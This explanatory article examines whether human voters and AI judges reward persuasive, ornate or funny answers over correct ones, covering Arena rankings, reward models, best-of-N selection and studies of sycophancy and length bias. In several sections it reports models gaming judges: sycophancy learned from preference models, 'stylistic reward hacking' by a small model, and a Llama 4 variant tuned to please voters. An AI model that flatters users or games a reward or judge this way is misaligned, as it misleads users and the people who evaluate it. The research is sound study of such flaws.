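# Persuasive, Rhetorical and Funny Answers: Do Human and AI Judges Reward Style over Substance?

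## How judgments of AI answers become scores and rewards

Many requests to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no answer key. Examples include requests for a poem or for advice on sleeping better. Developers therefore ask judges which of two answers is better. A judge may be a paid annotator, a member of the public, an expert or another language model. The judges' choices determine models' rankings on public leaderboards, and developers also train models on such choices, so models can learn preferences that judges share. One suspected preference is for style. Judges may choose a confident, ornate or amusing answer over a dull one, perhaps even when the dull one is right.

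### One comparison

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is the best-known place to compare AI answers. A visitor types a question, such as "Why does ice float?" The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote at once that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

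*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, gives a practical reason for asking people to choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten: it is easier to ask each person which answer they prefer than to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Later evidence supports this. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and such votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period. People's standard for an acceptable answer therefore changed, but their judgment of which answer was better stayed stable in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, as the stronger model's share of the decisive votes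 remained flat.

The judge can also be a language model. A developer writes instructions, pastes in the question and both answers, and asks for a verdict. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a widely copied set of instructions from a chat test called MT-Bench. Under these instructions, the judge should weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the order and length of the answers. Because creativity is on the list, a judge that gives some credit for lively wording is arguably following its instructions. Model judges are attractive because of their price. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes them as orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotators.

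A model judge can score one answer at a time, choose between two, or rank a longer list (*Fairness or Fluency?*, 2026). In the experiments in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time gave two answers the same score 67% of the time. The study then had the judge compare the answers directly in 3,662 tied pairs where a reference judgment favoured one answer. The judge picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. However, according to the study, direct comparison can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks.

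### From votes to a leaderboard score

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking, because each vote concerns only two models. Arena turns the pile into one number per model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a and b are equally strong, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as a's strength increases relative to b's. It depends only on the difference between their strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change it.

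Suppose A wins 60% of its decisive votes against B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405. Leaderboards usually convert this to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A 60% win rate is then a lead of about 70 points. The formula also predicts the results of matches that have never taken place. If B beats a third model 60% of the time, the two gaps add up to 0.811, and A should beat the third model in about 69% of votes.

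With many models and many thousands of votes, the gaps are never perfectly consistent with each other, so the software searches for the set of strengths that would make the actual votes most likely. New and leading models appear in more battles than others, and Arena (2026) reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores.

Small differences in votes can change a model's rank near the top of a leaderboard. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's open-source ranking code, includes a sample leaderboard, now dated, with Google's gemini-2.5-pro first at 1124 points and gemini-2.5-flash tenth at 1061. On the Elo scale, a 63-point lead means that the first model should beat the tenth in 59% of votes. A habit of wording that wins a few extra votes in every hundred could therefore move a model several places, because the basic formula counts those votes the same as votes for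 a better answer.

### From votes to a reward

Developers also use comparisons to train models. A model produces too many answers in training for people to read, so developers first build a substitute for them, called a preference model or reward model. They modify a language model to output a single number for a question and an answer. Then they train it on pairs of answers from which a judge has already chosen one, adjusting it until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

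The standard method, as Lambert describes it, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two answers instead of two competitors. For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the preference model gives to the judge's choice. If the two answers score the same, the penalty is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Any feature of the text that helps predict the choice reduces the penalty, whether that feature is accuracy or a pleasant tone. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) cites a large preference model from the AI company Anthropic that matched the human choice on only about 72% of pairs.

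Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this number to train a language model. Developers first teach the model to answer questions by having it imitate good examples. They then collect judges' choices and use them to build a preference model. Finally, the language model answers a stream of questions, the preference model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and hard optimisation tends to exploit its flaws. Despite the name, some of the feedback can come from model judges. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 learned helpfulness from people's choices and harmlessness from an AI's.

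Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a preference model. The language model generates N answers to the same question, and the preference model scores them all to select the best one. This does not change the language model. Increasing N gives the preference model's scores more influence over the final answer. Sharma and colleagues varied N from 1 to 32 in one experiment and up to 4,096 in another.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can magnify a slight preference. Suppose one in ten of a model's answers contains a joke, and the preference model scores a joking answer slightly above an equally good serious one. If the answers are otherwise equal, the best of 16 will contain a joke about 81% of the time, and the best of 32 about 97%. The size of the bonus doesn't matter here, because any bonus breaks the tie. Real answers differ in other ways, which would weaken the effect, but a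 weak preference among judges can still strongly affect which answers users see.

### What counts as style

Substance is what an answer claims and whether those claims are correct, complete and relevant. Style is how the same content is worded and laid out, including tone, ornament, humour, length, headings and bullet points. Here is one answer to the question about ice, written four ways.

| Wording | Answer |
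|---|---|
| Plain | Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. Ice is therefore less dense than liquid water, so it floats. |
| Persuasive | There is no doubt about this one. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. Ice is therefore, quite simply, less dense than liquid water, and that is exactly why it floats. |
| Ornate | Frost swells what it seizes: water, freezing, grows by about 9%, and the ice, less dense than the liquid it has left, rides upon it like a pale ship. |
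| Funny | Water handles freezing the way many of us handle Christmas: it expands, by about 9%. That leaves ice less dense than liquid water, so it floats, and it didn't even have to join a gym. |

All four answers give the same facts about expansion, lower density and floating. A judge who cares only about substance should call any two of them a tie. The ornate answer uses rhetorical wording, which decorates a claim with figures of speech, imagery and rhythm. The persuasive answer adds emphasis and a tone of certainty, which may make readers more likely to accept the claim but give them no further reason to.

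Even in this small example, style and substance are not completely separate. "There is no doubt" is harmless when the physics is settled, but before a shaky claim it would be a false statement about the evidence, which is a fault of substance.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang contrast two imaginary models, one that is factual and good at code but terse, and another that is less accurate but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. They also point out that style and substance can't always be separated, since explaining a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may well make it better.

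Examples raise the same difficulty. Adding to the plain answer that a full bottle of water can crack in the freezer makes the text livelier, but it also gives the reader evidence that water expands. Layout is also hard to isolate. Lambert illustrates format with two answers on how to sleep better, one a single sentence and the other full of headings and lists. The second is prettier, but it also contains advice that the first lacks, about morning light and seeing a clinician. A judge who preferred it might be responding to the layout or to the advice. Even when two answers make identical claims, a clear order can help a reader grasp points that are hard to find in a solid block of text, so liking that kind of style is not obviously a mistake.

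An answer can be persuasive because it gives better reasons, which is a merit of substance, or because of its wording alone. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, label pairs of answers for a list of features, including which answer "makes a more compelling case and is more persuasive". Either sound evidence or a commanding tone could earn an answer that label. If judges favour answers that carry it, they may be rewarding good argument, which would not be a concern. The narrower term "persuasive wording" covers only wording that makes a reader more likely to accept a claim without adding a reason or evidence for it. By the same rule, a false answer that invents supporting facts differs from a true one in substance, however smoothly it reads.

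### Three claims that need different evidence

The complaint that AI judges reward style over substance bundles together three claims.

The weakest claim is that judges like a style. To support it, a study has to compare answers that differ in only one feature, or hold the other features fixed in the analysis. The cleanest design is to rewrite an answer, as in the ice example, check that the facts haven't changed, and see which version judges prefer. The alternative is to estimate the effect from existing human votes, as Arena does with style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* argues that in comparison data alone, the quality of answers and a judge's liking for their presentation are perfectly confounded, so separating them requires a further assumption, which has to be stated and tested.

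The next claim is that style outweighs errors. To test this, a study must compare a well-written wrong answer with a plain right one, and someone must be able to say reliably which is which. The study also needs a baseline, because judges pick wrong answers for other reasons, such as not knowing the subject. Suppose judges choose the false answer 30% of the time when both answers are plain, and 45% of the time when the false one is better written. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the true answer leads by 0.85 when both are plain, and the better writing reduces that lead by 0.65. Style does not outweigh truth in this invented example, since the true answer still wins more often than not. But it changes 15 verdicts in every hundred, enough to worry anyone training a model on them.

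The last claim is that optimisation turns judges' liking for a feature into a fault in the model. This concerns what happens to the model afterwards, so a survey of judges can't establish it. The evidence has to show the feature growing as developers optimise harder, by raising N in best-of-N sampling or training for longer, while accuracy or usefulness falls, or at least fails to keep up with the score. It also needs a comparison, because the model may have picked up the habit earlier. Sharma and colleagues made two such comparisons in their study of sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. They ran best-of-N with the ordinary preference model and again with the same model prompted to favour truthful answers. They also measured sycophancy throughout reinforcement learning, including at the start, when the model was already somewhat sycophantic.

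Proving one of these claims does not prove the next. Judges might enjoy jokes and still penalize every wrong answer. In an experiment, they might fall for eloquent falsehoods that no model would happen to produce in training. In the best-of-32 example, a habit becomes dominant even though all the available answers are equally correct, so training could fill a model's answers with jokes without making them less accurate.

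## Three views of what a preference for style means

Researchers who agree that judges like a certain style still disagree about whether this is a problem. Critics think that attractive wording displaces truth. Defenders reply that how an answer is written is part of its quality, so judges are right to care about it. Other researchers treat style as one of many influences on votes, and want to estimate its effect and report it separately. These views can be combined, as the people who run Arena do when they defend the appeal of style and also publish rankings that adjust for it.

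### Wording displaces truth

Critics first point out that judges can see tone and layout at a glance, but need time, and often knowledge they don't have, to check a date or a dosage. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) gave judges answers with planted mistakes and found that human judges seldom checked facts unless an error was glaring. Crowd workers were the worst at checking, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. Wu and Aji suspect that the general public reads AI answers similarly, which would make this a safety problem as well as a flaw in rankings.

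Good wording is also easy to produce, since a model can make any answer look thorough, even when it lacks the knowledge to get the answer right. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The baseline was itself a version of GPT-4, so it scored 50% against its own answers. Its score rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. The model's knowledge was the same each time, although some of the extra detail may have been useful to a reader.

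A rough calculation shows what these premises would have to look like for wording to beat truth. Suppose a judge compares a plain true answer with a well-worded false one. With probability c, the judge notices the error and votes for the true answer. Otherwise the judge goes by the wording, and picks the better-worded answer with probability w. Then

P(false answer wins) = (1 − c) × w

If better wording wins 70% of the unchecked comparisons, the false answer wins a majority only when judges catch fewer than about 29% of errors. If they catch half, it wins 35% of the time, compared with 25% if wording made no difference. So style outweighs truth only if judges are very inattentive, but it can spoil a fair number of verdicts even when they are more careful. The formula also assumes that judges punish the errors they notice, but Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 sometimes preferred an answer with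 several major errors to a short correct one even after detecting errors.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, focus instead on how a judge combines several criteria into a single verdict. A developer may tell a model judge to consider correctness, safety and style without saying how much each should count, so the judge has to weight them somehow. Feuer and colleagues call these unstated weights an implicit bias, as opposed to an explicit bias that the developer writes into the instructions. In their tests, the overall verdicts tracked the judges' style scores almost perfectly. One small model gave long, preachy, blandly polite answers to everything and ranked above GPT-4, behaviour they call "stylistic reward hacking".

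They also doubt that one ranking can apply to every subject unless it mostly measures style. Medicine and programming have different standards for a correct answer, but a confident tone and neat headings look the same in both. When they replaced the carefully filtered questions of one popular test with questions from non-technical internet forums such as AskHistorians, the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the ranking mostly measures style, but a model that is better at most things would also keep its place.

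Christoph Heilig, of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, worries about model judges in particular. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, his research, which had not yet been peer reviewed, found that OpenAI's GPT models rated ornate nonsense highly for literary quality. Companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work when developing new systems, so Heilig thinks one version could pass this preference on to the next. Henry Shevlin, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agrees that such text can mislead a model, but says it isn't clear to him that people are very different.

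### Surge AI's attack on Arena

The harshest critic is the company Surge AI. *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, an essay by its research team that uses Arena's earlier name, compares the site to a medical system that rates doctors by asking internet users to vote after two seconds of listening. Plato made a similar comparison in the *Gorgias*, where a pastry cook prosecutes a doctor before a jury of children.

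Surge sells human annotation to AI developers, so it would benefit if they stopped trusting free votes from the public. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* adds that public benchmarks help Surge sell research, data and evaluation products. Arena has a commercial interest too, since its leaderboard is its main asset.

Surge AI complains in an essay that Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers who skim the answers and click on a favourite. It says they have no incentive to be careful, and nobody removes those who repeatedly miss invented facts. It argues that the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard are to write longer answers and add bold headings, bullet points and emojis. The essay gives two examples of voters choosing a wrong answer. One winning answer misstated when Dorothy says a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz*. The other claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size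 as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has about 1.8 times the area.

Surge also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Two people who chose between two answers by tossing coins would disagree half the time, so at face value the votes carry almost no information about quality as Surge sees it. But the essay's heading for this figure, "52% Wrong", goes too far. Arena asks its voters which answer is better, not which is more accurate, and on a request for a poem two careful readers can disagree without either being wrong. A disagreement also doesn't show that style caused it.

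There is also some evidence that the votes have value. Feuer and colleagues, who are critical of preference rankings, compared the standing of eight leading models on Arena with their standing on two collections of questions with known answers. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.68. These are well below the 0.94 correlation between the two collections, but they would be surprising if voters ignored substance. However, eight models is a small sample, and models that know more may also write better.

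Surge's other example is a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta. When someone asked it the time, it responded with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no answer. Surge says Meta tuned this version to do well on the leaderboard. Arena's statement from April 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, largely supports this. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model to optimize for human preference. This is good evidence that a developer tried to please voters, but it doesn't show how much accuracy Meta gave up, if any.

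### What the critics concede

Unlike Surge, which concedes almost nothing, the academic critics concede a good deal. Wu and Aji point out that a detailed, accurate explanation of black holes may be useless to an eight-year-old, and that a draft email with a mistake in it can still have some value. They count clarity and tone as part of an answer's language quality. They object to a single combined score, and would have judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When they tried this, GPT-4 became better at rating accuracy, but crowd workers did not improve much.

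Feuer and colleagues treat style as part of helpfulness. They also see some value in approximating the preferences of an average person, and they accept that no judge can choose between answers without some bias. They want developers to put as much of that bias as possible into the written instructions, where others can dispute it. They studied only one test that uses model judges, and they warn against assuming that all such tests share its bias.

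### Manner as part of a good answer

Li and colleagues found that style strongly affected Arena's rankings, which did not surprise them. They wrote that people's preferences depend on "not just what you say, but how you say it."

The defence is easiest to accept for requests where style is most of what the user wants. In the Latent Space podcast episode *In the Arena*, Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena gave emails and stories as examples of requests with no ground truth to score against. Someone who asks for a wedding toast wants it to be funny, and a judge who ignored the jokes would be judging it badly. Users can even want rudeness. When Arena sorted answers by tone, very negative ones beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena's explanation, a plausible guess from the pattern of votes, is that some users ask a chatbot to roast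 them and then reward the one that does it properly.

Defenders of a preference for style need a stronger argument for factual questions, and Aristotle supplied one in his *Rhetoric*. He thought that true and just positions are naturally easier to argue for than their opposites, so when they lose, their advocates have argued badly. He also thought that some audiences will not follow an exact scientific demonstration, so a speaker has to persuade them by other means. On this account, rhetoric helps an audience judge well because it helps them see how strong a good case is.

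Something similar may hold for AI answers. A voter who can't check a fact can often check whether an answer gives reasons, whether they fit together, and whether it deals with the obvious objection. Clear and forceful writing makes these things easier to see. If true answers tend to have better reasons, judges who reward the more persuasive answer will usually reward the truer one. It is also less alarming on this view that good wording is easy to produce, because when both answers are well written, they differ only in substance.

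This argument depends on a premise that could easily be false. Language models can invent a supporting reason with about as little effort as they can add a heading, and an invented reason may look just as good as a real one to someone who can't check it. To test the premise, researchers need to check whether the answers that judges call persuasive are more often correct, and whether this still holds when a model is trying to defend a falsehood.

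Another test is whether judges' preference for style depends on the request. If they reward wit because it serves the reader, they should reward it in a toast and ignore or penalize it in instructions for taking a medicine. If a joke raises the score equally in both, the defence that style serves the reader looks weak.

Defenders also make concessions. Aristotle said that in fairness a speaker should win on the facts alone, that style matters largely because of the defects of audiences, and that nobody teaches geometry in fine language. Chiang and Angelopoulos said that a good fixed test of historical facts will show whether a model is good at historical facts, and that Arena measures something else. They also acknowledged that about 20 to 30% of Arena's users come with coding questions, which makes its users unlike the general public, so a style that suits them may not suit a worried patient.

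### Style as a quantity to estimate

People who want to measure style think much of this argument can stay unresolved. Li and colleagues say that the choice between their terse, accurate model and their flowery, less accurate one can't be made on a single scale, so a leaderboard should show how much of each model's score comes from substance and how much from style.

Chiang and Angelopoulos defended this neutrality in the Latent Space interview. They said that people are biased in various ways, but that it isn't clear whether this is good or bad, and they try not to judge it. Some visitors want to know which model would win if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted, while others don't care. At the time, Arena offered the adjusted ranking as an option because making it the default would have imposed the team's opinion. But an unadjusted default is also a choice, and it gives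 style whatever weight the voters happened to give it.

Dubois and colleagues came to the same idea from a practical problem. AlpacaEval's designers had not corrected for the automatic judge's preference for long answers, because people showed a similar preference. After the test became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit this bias in ways that probably would not have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues therefore used statistics to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length.

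Their correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement of borderline statistical significance. If the automatic judge had favored long answers only because they were better, removing the effect of length should have lowered its agreement with people, not raised it. But closer agreement with Arena does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface features over qualities that are harder to assess, such as factuality.

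This approach works only if researchers can measure the feature they want to remove. Length and headings are easy to count. Arena has since added emojis, which are also easy, and emotional tone, which it has a language model classify. Persuasive wording and humour would be harder still to measure. The feature also must not be a stand-in for quality, and Li and colleagues admit that length may be one.

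*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval still varied between 23% and 29% depending on how long the researchers told it to write. Their explanation is that many requests don't have a well-defined right length. They propose stating the desired length in the request and checking whether the model respects it. This is close to the defenders' position, because it makes the proper style depend on what the user asked for.

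Surge makes a more basic objection in its essay, dismissing Arena's corrections as an attempt to patch a broken foundation. It has a serious point, because subtracting the influence of headings from a vote removes a distortion but can't add a fact-check that the voter never made. If voters did weigh substance as well as style, though, their votes contain information about substance that the correction could recover.

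### The questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much weight a developer should give to charm, and experiments can't settle that part. Most of the disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can answer.

1. What do people favour when two answers are otherwise equal? All sides expect style to have some effect here. Defenders should expect the effect to change with the request, and critics should expect much the same pull whether or not the style is useful. If it varies a great deal, a single adjustment for all votes will be too large for some requests and too small for others.

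2. Which answer wins when wording and truth conflict? This depends on how many errors judges catch and how strongly wording sways them when they catch none. Critics and defenders make opposite bets on both.

3. Are model judges worse than people? The critics disagree among themselves. Wu and Aji found that models caught errors that crowd workers missed, whereas Heilig thinks models have a taste for nonsense that most readers would reject.

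4. Does training amplify the preference? Surge says that an industry which optimizes for votes will get models that combine invented facts with nice formatting. Arena, answering different critics, who had accused it of letting large companies test many private versions of their models, insisted that any non-trivial gain in score must come from substantial improvements to the model. That answers Surge only if a model that people like better is always a better model, which is the point in dispute.

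5. Can anyone remove the influence of style without removing quality along with it? Dubois and colleagues think that statistics can do this for length, and Wu and Aji would ask for separate scores in the first place. So far the main evidence for the length correction is that it brings a model judge closer to human voters. The critics would need to see it bring the ranking closer to independent checks of correctness.

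## What people favour when other qualities are equal

People who compare AI answers usually record only which one they chose, so researchers who want to know why have to infer the reasons from the text. Sharma and colleagues did this in 2023 with Anthropic's helpfulness data, a large collection of paired answers in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful of each pair. They drew 15,000 pairs at random and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on about two dozen features, including how persuasive, funny, entertaining, engaging, authoritative and truthful they were. For each feature, GPT-4 could pick one answer or call a tie.

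The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weight for each feature that best predicts the workers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ...)))

Here φ₁ is +1 if A has more of the first feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they tie, and α₁ is that feature's weight. This is still the Bradley–Terry formula, but each feature now contributes to the gap between the two answers, and the gap is the sum of those contributions. Setting one φ to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the effect of that feature, all else equal.

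The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in 1,000 pairs held back for testing. Anthropic's large preference model, trained on the same data, reached 72%. So two dozen crude labels predict these choices nearly as well as a large network that uses the full text, although both are wrong more than a quarter of the time.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer with a feature that has this full effect wins 56% of the time against an otherwise equal rival, which gives the feature a weight of 0.241, the natural logarithm of 56/44. Weights add up, so an answer with two such features has an advantage of 0.482 and wins about 62% of the time, and one with four wins about 72%. A model that combines several features could therefore gain a good deal, provided the features are separate and the workers aren't rewarding the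 same quality under several names.

The same calculation can favour a less truthful answer. If truthfulness also had a weight of 0.241, an answer with two attractive features would beat a plain but more truthful one 56% of the time. Real choices may differ from this hypothetical figure, because GPT-4's label records which answer is more truthful but not by how much, and a worker may overlook a small error but not a glaring one. Sharma and colleagues' separate experiment with well-written misconceptions comes closer to testing whether attractive features can outweigh truthfulness.

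### Persuasive and funny answers in the helpfulness data

Sharma and colleagues plot the individual effects on a chart but give no figures in the text for persuasive, funny or entertaining answers. The text does show that none of these three effects can exceed the ceiling of about 6 points. Truthfulness and matching the user's beliefs and preferences were among the stronger predictors, and workers favoured both. Matching the user was consistently among the most predictive features when the researchers left out parts of the data or dropped other features, but an authoritative tone was more predictive in some of these checks.

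That last result is the best evidence about persuasive wording. GPT-4's instructions described authoritative answers as "written in confident, commanding, or forceful ways" and as possibly lacking nuance. A commanding tone gives no reason to believe an answer, so if workers favour it when truthfulness is held fixed, they are rewarding wording.

The feature that Sharma and colleagues named "persuasive" is harder to interpret, because an answer that "makes a more compelling case" may simply have better reasons. The regression partly corrects for this by also holding fixed GPT-4's labels for truthfulness, logical soundness and the use of references, so any remaining effect of persuasiveness should be closer to an effect of wording. But the labels are rough, and a good reason that needs no citation, such as the bottle of water that cracks in the freezer, could make an answer more persuasive without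 changing its label for the use of references.

The estimate for humour has a different problem, because jokes are probably rare in this data. The method assumes that every weight is close to zero (a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.01), and it takes many pairs to shift that assumption. In a rough calculation that ignores all other features, a feature that differed in 10,000 pairs and won 56% of them would have an estimated effect of about 55%. If one answer was funnier in only 500 pairs, and the funnier answer won 60% of those, the estimate would be barely above 50%. A negligible effect for humour could therefore mean that workers don't care about jokes, or just that they saw very few.

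It is also odd to measure the effect of humour with everything else equal, because "entertaining" and "engaging" are separate features in the regression. Holding them fixed means comparing answers that differ in humour but are equally entertaining and engaging, yet jokes are usually meant to entertain. The regression is likely to spread the credit for a good joke over several features.

### Arena votes, property by property

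In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Li and colleagues who analysed style for Arena, used the same kind of regression on Arena votes. Arena's voters write their own questions, so they have more of a stake in the answer than paid workers do. The sample contained 5,240 pairs of answers, covering ten kinds of request plus a group of unsafe ones. GPT-4-Turbo annotated the answers for 29 properties, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers fitted a separate regression for each kind of request.

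The clearest result is that people preferred answers with fewer severe errors. Averaged over all kinds of request and with all else equal, such answers won 62.9% of the time. The figure was 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones, which is essentially no preference. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76.2%, 58.0% and 50.1%. This comparison somewhat favours GPT-4-Turbo, because it had also found and graded the errors and so was partly agreeing with itself. When four of the researchers checked a sample, they accepted the full list of errors for only 75 of 100 answers, but noise in the labels is unlikely to explain the drop from severe errors to minor ones. Because voters don't penalise minor errors, style can decide between two answers that are both roughly right.

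Voters also disliked answers that admitted a limitation, such as being unable to look something up. They may have been penalizing the missing help rather than the candour, since an answer that admits it can't help usually doesn't. Voters paid little attention to whether an answer corrected a mistake in the question. When a question expressed a personal opinion, the property voters favoured most was support for that opinion.

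For functional writing, such as emails, job applications and news articles, persuasion and rhetorical devices were both among the three properties that voters favoured least. Persuasion was also in the bottom three for miscellaneous requests. Yet an authoritative tone was in the top three for functional writing and for exam questions. Li and colleagues counted an answer as persuasive if it tried to convince the user to believe or do something, and as authoritative if it projected confidence and expertise. So voters apparently liked answers that sounded confident, but gave no credit for attempts to convince them.

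This fits the result for authoritative answers in Anthropic's data and suggests that "people reward persuasive wording" is too broad a claim. There is fairly good evidence that people reward confident wording, but the evidence that they reward open attempts to convince them is absent or slightly negative.

Arena's data also provide little evidence about humour and ornament. The average answer scored 0.08 out of 3 for humour, 0.04 for informal expressions such as slang and emojis, and 0.16 for metaphors, irony and other rhetorical devices, compared with 2.54 for clarity. The lowest score above zero is 1, so at most about 8% of the answers contained any humour. In a typical group of 400 pairs, that is at most about 64 humorous answers out of 800, which is few for a regression with 29 properties.

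For creative writing requests, where ornament is arguably most useful, the three properties voters favoured most were novelty, freedom from severe errors, and adherence to the user's stated requirements. Humour and rhetorical devices were not among the top three.

The study's most useful finding for the dispute between critics and defenders is that voters' preferences varied greatly with the request. A friendly tone was in their top three for chat and questions about values, but in their bottom three for language-processing tasks such as translation and summarizing. Defenders of style predicted this sort of pattern. The results for length fit their view less well. Length was in the top three for advice, conversation and code, and a programmer who wants a working function has no obvious use for a longer answer, although the extra text may have contained an explanation.

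Li and colleagues also showed that scores are easy to shift once you know what a judge favours. When they told GPT-4-Turbo to aim for the three properties that a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge favoured most, GPT-4-Turbo's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 50% to 82%.

### Answers that sound like a person

Many developers make their assistants warm and chatty because they assume users like it. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) tested this assumption with a measure of how human an answer sounds. They used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said", and after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. "Hello!" scores above zero, and a string of computer code scores below. The scores tended to match the judgments of four annotators who labelled texts as human-like or not.

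Across five preference datasets, the answers that judges preferred sounded less human on average than the ones they rejected. The largest gap was only about 4%, in PRISM, a collection of conversations that about 1,500 participants in many countries had with over 20 models. The preferred replies to greetings were instead 3% more human-like, though this difference was not statistically significant.

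These comparisons hold only the question fixed, so the answers can differ in more than style. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a model how old it was. One answer was that it was 30, and the preferred answer was that it was an AI without a physical form, which sounds less human but is also true. In another example, the losing answer to a programming question cheerfully offered to help, while the winning answer started explaining. Chatty answers may have lost because they contained less information.

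In a more controlled test, Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less human, using 500 pairs in which the less human-like answer had won. They then chose 500 questions on which its answers sounded clearly less human than the original model's, and had three people compare each pair. The less human version won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, a difference small enough to be chance. The result was close to even because the annotators' tastes differed. In their comments, some liked the original for being "friendly" and "engaging", while others found it "too friendly" or preferred the new version because it was "less wordy".

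This is weak evidence that people dislike a human-like tone, but decent evidence that they don't reliably reward it. It doesn't extend to humour, because the measure mostly picks up first-person pronouns and warmth, and a dry joke might score quite low.

### What people say they want and what they rate highly

Unlike Arena's voters, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were to them before talking to any model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these ratings with what the same people later rewarded when scoring answers. Its sample covers 1,396 participants, who scored 29,347 answers from 1 to 100, with up to four models answering each opening question. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average importance ratings were 89.6 for helpful and relevant answers, 88.7 for factual and informative ones, and 69.8 for creative and inspiring ones.

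The ratings themselves varied with more concrete features. The table shows how much an answer's rating changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between answers to the same question. The estimates control for the question, the model, the answer's position on the screen and the other measured features.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points) |
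|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the question | +3.69 |
| Lists, headings and bold text | +1.93 |
| Coherence (few visible defects) | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and reminders that it is an AI | −2.14 |

In a typical conversation, a participant's highest and lowest ratings were 52 points apart, so a longer answer had a noticeable advantage but was far from certain to win.

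The effect of length is hard to isolate because longer answers usually contain more information. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the effect of length there was only 1.84 points. Two answers from one model are less likely to differ in quality, so this smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of length with all else equal. If so, much of the apparent preference for length in the first comparison was due to other qualities of the longer answers.

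Participants also found longer answers more factual and informative. Chen and colleagues intended the density of numbers and names in the text as a measure of informativeness, but it had almost no connection with participants' impressions. This could mean that people treat length as a sign of knowledge, as critics of voting might argue, or that counting numbers and names is a poor way to measure information. Nobody checked the facts in these answers, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

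A similar doubt applies to the comparison between stated and rewarded preferences. People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give more weight to the text measure designed to capture it. At least part of this mismatch comes from the text measures rather than poor self-knowledge, because the same people did give higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. Specific complaints were also informative, since participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less weight to length in their other conversations.

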